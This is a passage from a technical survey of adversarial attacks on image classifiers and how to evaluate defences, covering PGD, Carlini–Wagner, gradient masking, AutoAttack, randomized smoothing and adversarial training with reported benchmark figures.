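*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two within a single run gave a stronger attack than either alone. A tester with time for only two runs would probably learn more by changing the loss than by repeating the same attack from a new random start.

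### One hundred thousand restarts

A neural network's loss has no simple shape, so researchers had reason to fear that gradient steps would usually end at poor local maxima. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested this on a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, using both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball and ran it until the loss levelled off.

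For each image and network, the runs ended with similar losses and no extreme outliers. Their end points, however, were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have reached them.

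They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients of the loss would not find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every such "first-order" attack. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The 100,000 runs can't rule this out, because they all used the same method and could all have missed the same maxima.

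Later attacks on the networks they released are a fair test of the conjecture. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) kept PGD but changed the loss. This lowered accuracy from the 89.3% in the original tests to 88.36% on the MNIST network, and from 45.8% to 44.03% on the CIFAR-10 network. These are small drops after two years of effort, so the conjecture held up well for these two networks. They are weaker evidence about PGD with cross-entropy on other models, as the gap of nearly eight points on ImageNet shows.

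### How the attack changes the score

The same 2017 paper tested three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at ε = 8/255. One was trained normally, one on FGSM examples, and one on seven-step PGD examples to minimise the worst loss within the ball. The table shows the share of test images each network labelled correctly.

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
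| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM after a small random step | 25.1% | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

As in the ImageNet tests by Kurakin's group, training on FGSM examples stopped only the one-step attack. FGSM lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 31 points, PGD with seven steps lowered it by another six, and PGD with 20 steps by four more. Other settings did not reduce it much further. Accuracy was 46.8% under a 30-step attack using the margin loss, so cross-entropy was slightly better for the attacker here.

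Their PGD-trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, and 95.6% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Under PGD its accuracy depended on both steps and restarts:

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The weakest of these PGD attacks uses 40 gradients per image and the strongest uses 2,000. The extra computation raises the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%. This increase is compatible with the concentrated losses in the restart study, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image close to the decision boundary.

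The group also used PGD for transfer attacks. Perturbations from one ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of a separately trained copy to 0.0%, compared with 4.1% when such a network was attacked directly with the same seven steps. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred perturbations too, so the direct attack evidently missed some adversarial examples. Perturbations from a narrower ordinary network reduced accuracy to 10.9%. Those from the PGD-trained network transferred poorly to the ordinary one, which still labelled 79.7% of the images correctly.

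FGSM perturbations did less damage in these tests, leaving 21.3% accuracy when they transferred between ordinary copies and 34.9% when they came from the narrower network. Kurakin's group had found the opposite on ImageNet, where one-step perturbations transferred more reliably. Which attack transfers better seems to depend on the networks and settings, so a transfer test should include both attacks. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network kept 95.7% accuracy against the strongest attack (100 steps, 20 runs) when the perturbations came from a copy, and 89.3% when they came from the network itself.

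### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD searches for a change within a fixed radius that causes an error, whereas a minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error on a given image. The optimiser-based search of Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-distance attack, but it was slow.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses repeated linear approximations to find a small perturbation that changes the label. If a classifier with two classes has a linear score f(x) with gradient w, the nearest point on its boundary in ℓ2 is at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². With a score of 0.5 and a gradient of (3, 4), the distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and the perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08). For a neural network, DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the score and gradient, and repeats until the label changes.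 With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps to the nearest. Finally, it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

DeepFool usually took fewer than three iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for the older search and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took about a second per image, while the older search took more than 50. The ℓ2 comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ and had to use one radius for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. In ℓ∞ the gap was smaller, with DeepFool needing 0.8% of the largest pixel value and FGSM 2.4%. DeepFool always steps toward the boundary that appears nearest, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

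Carlini and Wagner designed a slower and more thorough attack. For a target class t, its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max(z_i over i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a margin loss, which falls as the logit for t rises relative to the others. As in the search of Szegedy and colleagues, c balances the two terms. The attack finds a good value by binary search. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. With κ = 0, the margin loss stops falling once the image reaches class t. A larger κ moves the image further past the boundary, which makes the example more likely to transfer to other models.

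The attack sets each altered pixel value to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w. This value always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixels stay valid without clipping.

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after trying seven objectives on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, it needed an average ℓ2 distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin loss on logits. The cross-entropy gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and ½ near the adversarial example, so no single value of the constant c could balance the loss and distance terms throughout the attack. PGD avoids this problem because it has no distance term.

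For untargeted attacks, their average ℓ2 distance was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. Their attacks typically took 10 to 100 times longer to run than earlier ones. The improvement was much smaller in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen targets, the basic iterative method, with a search for the smallest successful ε, had an average distance of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for their attack.

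The minimum distances found for a set of images give the measured robust accuracy at every radius. Suppose a model mislabels one of five images, and the smallest perturbations found for the others have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Its measured robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1. A fixed-radius attack at 0.5 gives only the 40% figure, but it uses all its computation on that radius, which makes it the natural choice for checking a claim such as "60% robust accuracy at 8/255". Minimum distances are more useful for comparing models over a range of radii or finding the radius at which a model begins to fail. Like measured robust accuracy, the distances found are upper bounds on the true values.

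A tester can also get minimum distances from a fixed-radius attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues did this to compare fixed-radius and minimum-distance attacks on one scale, where 100% means matching the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9% and the basic iterative method 94.6%. Although DeepFool was designed to find minimum distances, its Foolbox version scored only 46.8%.

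## Checking that a failed attack means a robust model

High accuracy under attack can come from a robust model or a weak attack, so anyone reading the score has to work out which one produced it.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between the upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a certificate. Croce and Hein report both for one MNIST network at ℓ∞ 0.3. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The gap between the bounds is 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. Bounds this close are unusual. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often fall well below the true value, particularly if the network wasn't trained with certification in mind. For most networks, only the upper bound is useful, and a weak attack will make it too high.

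### How defences hide their gradients

Gradient masking is a common reason for an attack to fail on a model that isn't robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found that these defences shatter the gradient, randomise it, or make it vanish or explode.

Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although the network's output can still change once the value passes 0.7. Athalye's group kept the real encoding when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. They named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation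 (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

Other defences make the gradient random by altering the image or the network differently each time. One ImageNet defence resized and padded every image at random. Its designers tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". Athalye's group averaged the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. This reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

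Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying. Scaling the gradient by 0.9 at each of 100 steps shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating network to move each input towards a more probable image, runs such a chain. BPDA avoided the problem by approximating the gradient instead of computing it through the whole chain.

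| Defence | Dataset (ℓ∞ 0.031) | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. The method of Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.031, while the other kept only 15% at 0.015. Adding thermometer encoding, one of the seven, to adversarial training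 lowered accuracy from 47% to 30%, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

### Warning signs

If an attacker with less knowledge or a smaller radius does better than a stronger one, the stronger attack has gone wrong. The usual signs are:

- FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does.
- A black-box or transfer attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack does.
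- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stops falling as the radius grows, or stays well above chance at a huge radius.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another network.

The huge-radius test is especially useful because its standard is the same for every model. An ℓ∞ radius above 0.5 lets the attack turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. If accuracy is still 40% at that radius, the attack has failed. The corresponding ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7.

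Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks can fail too, most often on models with random components. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide a failure. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified, the share correctly classified under both could be from 20% to 60%.

### Attacks built for one defence

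An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on how that defence works. Carlini's group think tests without one have very limited value, because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attack described as adaptive, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The sample wasn't random, but Tramèr and colleagues did not drop any defence after seeing its results.

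The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known tools and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Much of the work of designing them went into the loss, because many evaluations had used one whose maximum wasn't necessarily a successful attack. Suppose an attack must both change the label and evade a detector. Each goal has a score that is positive when the attack achieves it, and the loss is the sum of the two scores. An image scoring 5 and −1 gets a total of 4, although the detector catches it. An image scoring 1 and 1 succeeds but gets only 2, so even a perfect optimiser would select the first image over the second.

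Against several detectors, Tramèr's group avoided this by choosing an ordinary image from another class and making the adversarial image match its activations inside the network. They concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places their result in a longer cycle of defences being proposed and broken, including ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

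### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that leaves the evaluator no settings to get wrong. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the previous ones failed to change:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy chooses its own step size. It starts at 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
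2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. It covers cases where cross-entropy gives useless gradients.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary. It uses gradients of the logits, and can work when gradients of the usual loss are masked.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random-search queries and uses no gradients at all.

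The untargeted DLR loss is the negative of the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss, so it avoids the rounding to zero that affects cross-entropy gradients in very confident networks.

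Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The table shows how four of these models did against the four attacks, as accuracies in per cent. Wong's group trained the first with fast adversarial training, and Pang's group designed the second. The third, by Xiao's group, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones are kept and change the output abruptly. It was also one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study. The fourth is the MNIST network with the certificate.

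| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 | 46.06 |
| Pang's defence, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k largest activations, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
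| Certified network, MNIST | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected Pang's defence, while the DLR version broke it completely. FAB found no adversarial examples on the third model, where the black-box Square Attack did best. The DLR version was the most reliable across all 49 models. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy version was as much as 89 points behind.

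RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models on which the test should be reliable. An entry must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Its designers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. These rules exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model robust, but they could also exclude a defence that works, so absence from the leaderboard is weak evidence about a defence's robustness.

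The maintainers also look for signs of masking. On the third model in the table, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. When Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard lists any better result from an outside attack beside AutoAttack's. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness without giving a warning. According to *Auto-ART*, a later attack by Guo's group beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack was designed for losses in which one term's gradient dominates another's.

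### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification falls outside the RobustBench rules. It adds noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) to restore the image before classification. The process is random, and calculating exact gradients through its many steps takes a lot of computation and memory. Early evaluations often approximated the gradient, and re-evaluations have since lowered many of their scores.

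*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) identifies one source of error as the adjoint method, which gives exact gradients in theory but in practice depends on a numerical solver that is sometimes inaccurate. Experiments by Lee and Kim showed that the method tends to overestimate robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the original gains as overestimated and cites a re-evaluation that put robust accuracy at 45.83%. In work summarised in *Auto-ART*, Kassis's group (2025) found that purification collapses once the attacker computes gradients correctly and the evaluator samples enough random draws, even when the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

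*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much work such a test takes. Its attack ran 100 PGD iterations on 64 images that the purified classifier had labelled correctly, and afterwards the classifier still labelled only nine correctly (14.1%). Some of the errors may be due to chance, because the purifier's random output sometimes causes mistakes on images that the classifier otherwise gets right. The attack took two days on two high-end GPUs. An earlier attempt, which trained a separate network to imitate the purifier, had used about 2,000 GPU-hours. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes it feasible to compute exact gradients with less memory.

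Newer papers report more of their checks, and these can reveal problems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages. Running its attack for longer, with one extra restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second purifier had not converged. At a radius of 128/255, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% on a sample of ten pages. That radius is just above 0.5, so an attacker allowed to alter the whole image could turn any page plain grey. Either the task has so few possible answers that guessing would give these scores, or the attack is still missing adversarial examples.

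### How much of the checking can be automated

*Auto-ART*, a testing framework by Talluri, screens models before running slower attacks. One of its measures compares distances between classes with distances within classes in the network's last hidden layer. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%, this measure produced a similar ranking to AutoAttack (a rank correlation of 0.82) in about a thirtieth of the time. The measure is useful for deciding which models to test first, but it gives no bound on robust accuracy because it never searches for an adversarial example.

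The framework also screens for gradient masking and caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to have it. Its main signal is less convincing because it treats an average loss-gradient length above 0.1 as suspicious, while a model with vanishing gradients would score close to zero. One would also expect long gradients in a model that is simply vulnerable. One of the two leaderboard models it flagged was the fast-trained network in the table above, on which Square Attack did much worse than the gradient attacks, as it should when gradients are sound. Two other signals may catch what the gradient measure misses, but Talluri tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard.

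*Auto-ART* also tested the ten models in several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy in ℓ∞ alone, and their accuracy in the worst norm, usually ℓ1, was 23.5 points lower. The size of these gaps depends on the radius chosen for each norm.

A tailored attack is harder to automate than a fixed set of tests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could break published defences on their own. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on tidy code was a poor guide to success on research code. These scores date from March 2025 and don't measure what newer models can do. As with any other failed attack, an agent's failure to break a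 defence doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for networks of any size, including large ImageNet classifiers. Their method turns an ordinary network into a "smoothed" classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and outputs the label the network gives most often.

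Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label under this noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

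Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels at least 99% of noisy copies "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The proof relies on the worst case among all networks that give 99% "cat" votes on the original image. The network that loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the image is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. A perturbation of length 0.3 lowers that classifier's share of "cat" votes to 87%, and one of length 0.58 lowers it to 50%.

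The noise has a cost in clean accuracy, as the results on ImageNet show:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but obscures the image. The number of samples also limits the radius. Cohen's group used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ.

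The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network used alone. It covers one image at a time, with up to a 0.1% chance that the sampling has overstated the radius. It means that the label will stay the same, but that label may already be wrong. An attacker inside the radius may also be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program declines to answer.

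The certificate is also specific to ℓ2. A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.5/√150,528 each, or about a third of one brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows about 12 times as much. The certificate doesn't cover rotation, fog or any other change that takes the image outside the ℓ2 ball. The software that computes a certificate can also have bugs. *Auto-ART* cites a study by He's group that found some in three established verifiers for neural networks.

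### A checklist

Carlini's group published a much longer list of checks, each of which would have exposed a real flawed evaluation. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could still pass every item. This shorter version puts the quick checks first:

1. State the norm, the radius, the pixel scale, and what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can predict any random draws.
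2. Run the attack on a similar undefended model, and fix the code if accuracy hardly falls.
3. Plot accuracy against radius. It should fall to chance or below before an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5.
4. Compare attacks image by image. PGD should beat FGSM, and white-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, transfer attacks and 10,000 random perturbations.
5. Double the number of steps. If accuracy still falls, the attack has not converged.
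6. Run AutoAttack and investigate any warning it gives.
7. Design an attack on the complete defence, including any preprocessing or detector, and release the code and weights so that others can try.
8. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and report clean accuracy alongside the result.
9. Add a certified lower bound if the model allows one, with its norm, radius and failure probability.

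## Training a model against the attack and counting the cost

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images, which are recomputed as its weights change. Better attacks have lowered the accuracy of these networks on attacked images by a few percentage points, while lowering the accuracy of many other defended networks to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical in 2014, because FGSM needs so little computation. Their training loss gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM copy:

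½L(θ, x, y) + ½L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y).

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78% in the larger of the two networks tested. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it gives little indication of how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

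### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the worst loss in the ball is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it.

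For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, which was 0.96 in the earlier example with 3,072 weights. With labels y of +1 and −1, adversarial training of logistic regression therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Training against the attack is ordinary training with 0.96 deducted from every score. It can reduce the deduction by shrinking the weights on pixels that carry little information.

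For a neural network, the trainer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y). The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, which seems to complicate the calculation. Danskin's theorem removes the difficulty. If one perturbation δ* alone attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The trainer can find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights as if x + δ* were an ordinary training image.

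The theorem assumes a loss that is smooth in the weights, but common network layers have kinks. Mądry's group argue that this hardly matters, because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst loss in that region. The update may not lower the worst loss in the rest of the ball.

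Suppose a network has one weight θ, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, with losses 1 + θ and 2 − θ. At θ = 0 the second loss is larger, so training should raise θ. If the attack finds only the first perturbation, training lowers θ instead. At θ = −0.1, the loss on that perturbation has fallen to 0.9, but the worst loss has risen to 2.1. At θ = 0.5, both losses are 1.5, and any change in θ raises the worst loss. The paper's appendix claims that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst loss, but this tie shows that the claim can fail when there are several maximisers. The experiments are better evidence for the method. The loss under PGD fell steadily during training, and the resulting networks withstood most later attacks.

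### The training loop and its price

For each batch of images, PGD training does the following:

1. Start from a random perturbation of each image inside the ball.
2. Take K steps of PGD with the weights fixed.
3. Update the weights using the loss on the attacked images.

One random start per image is enough, since the image gets a new start in the next epoch (pass through the training data). With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

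Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a more exact count of the compute for a common ten-step recipe, measured in forward passes. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. The adversarial version uses 21 for the attack and six for the weight update, for a total of 27, or nine times as much.

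The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry's group trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the digits from clean images. A larger network learned a simple defence. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each compared single pixels with a threshold, so small changes to a pixel far below the threshold had no effect. This works for nearly black-and-white digits, which may help explain why MNIST scores are so much higher than those on colour photographs. But when the group built such features by hand into a network without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

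### How FGSM training collapses

Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation, but it can fail in at least two ways. One is label leaking, in which the network infers the correct label from the perturbation, as Kurakin's group had seen on ImageNet.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the other failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. All the runs below used the same techniques for speeding up ordinary training.

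| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its FGSM-trained model matched the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry's group had reported for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than FGSM training.

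The collapse in robustness is sudden. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), test accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply at around epoch 13, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this overfitting to gradient masking.

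A random start delays the problem but does not prevent it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) argues that randomness helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller, which is consistent with a short calculation. If each pixel value is shifted by a random amount between −ε and ε, moved by a step of ε, and then clipped, it ends up 0.75ε from the original on average. With a step of 1.25ε (10/255 here), the average is 0.86ε. With a step of 2ε, it is the full ε, as in plain FGSM, and both the 2ε version and plain FGSM collapsed in Wong's experiment. Andriushchenko's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps gradients inside the ball pointing in similar directions, so that a single step remains a good attack.

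Whether FGSM training collapses also depends on the radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a larger CIFAR-10 network. After plain FGSM training, robust accuracy was 61.6% at 4/255 but zero at 8/255, where clean accuracy was still 84.9%. With a random start, robust accuracy was 35.8% at 8/255 and zero at 10/255. The collapse doesn't show up in clean accuracy, so anyone training with FGSM should run PGD on held-out images after every epoch.

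### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower failure of its own. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through training and then declined, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In ordinary training, by contrast, running for longer seldom hurts test accuracy. They compared the best result during each run with the average over its last five epochs:

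| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under attack peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate. Lowering the rate more gradually gave a smoother accuracy curve but a lower peak. Common remedies for overfitting, such as weight penalties and image augmentation, did no better than early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. Only adding unlabelled data improved on early stopping.

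Early stopping also brought plain PGD training to an error rate of 43.2% under PGD, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed much better. Both results came from choosing the best epoch on the test images, which makes the error rates look slightly lower than they should. Choosing the epoch on a separate validation set avoids this.

### TRADES

Zhang's group introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split robust error into natural error, the share of clean images the network gets wrong, and boundary error, the share it gets right but misclassifies under attack. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, for a total robust error of 54.2%.

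TRADES has one loss term for each part. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for a single image is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they differ. Suppose there are two classes, and the attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the divergence is 0.311. With β = 5 the total is 1.66, nearly all of it from the second term.

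The second term penalises the network for changing its prediction, even when the original prediction was wrong. Because this term doesn't use the label, it can be computed on unlabelled images. The trainer can adjust β to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for stability.

Raising β can lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), tried several values of β on a CIFAR-10 network. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. The best value for their network was 3, while earlier work on another design had settled on 5.

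### Bigger models and generated images

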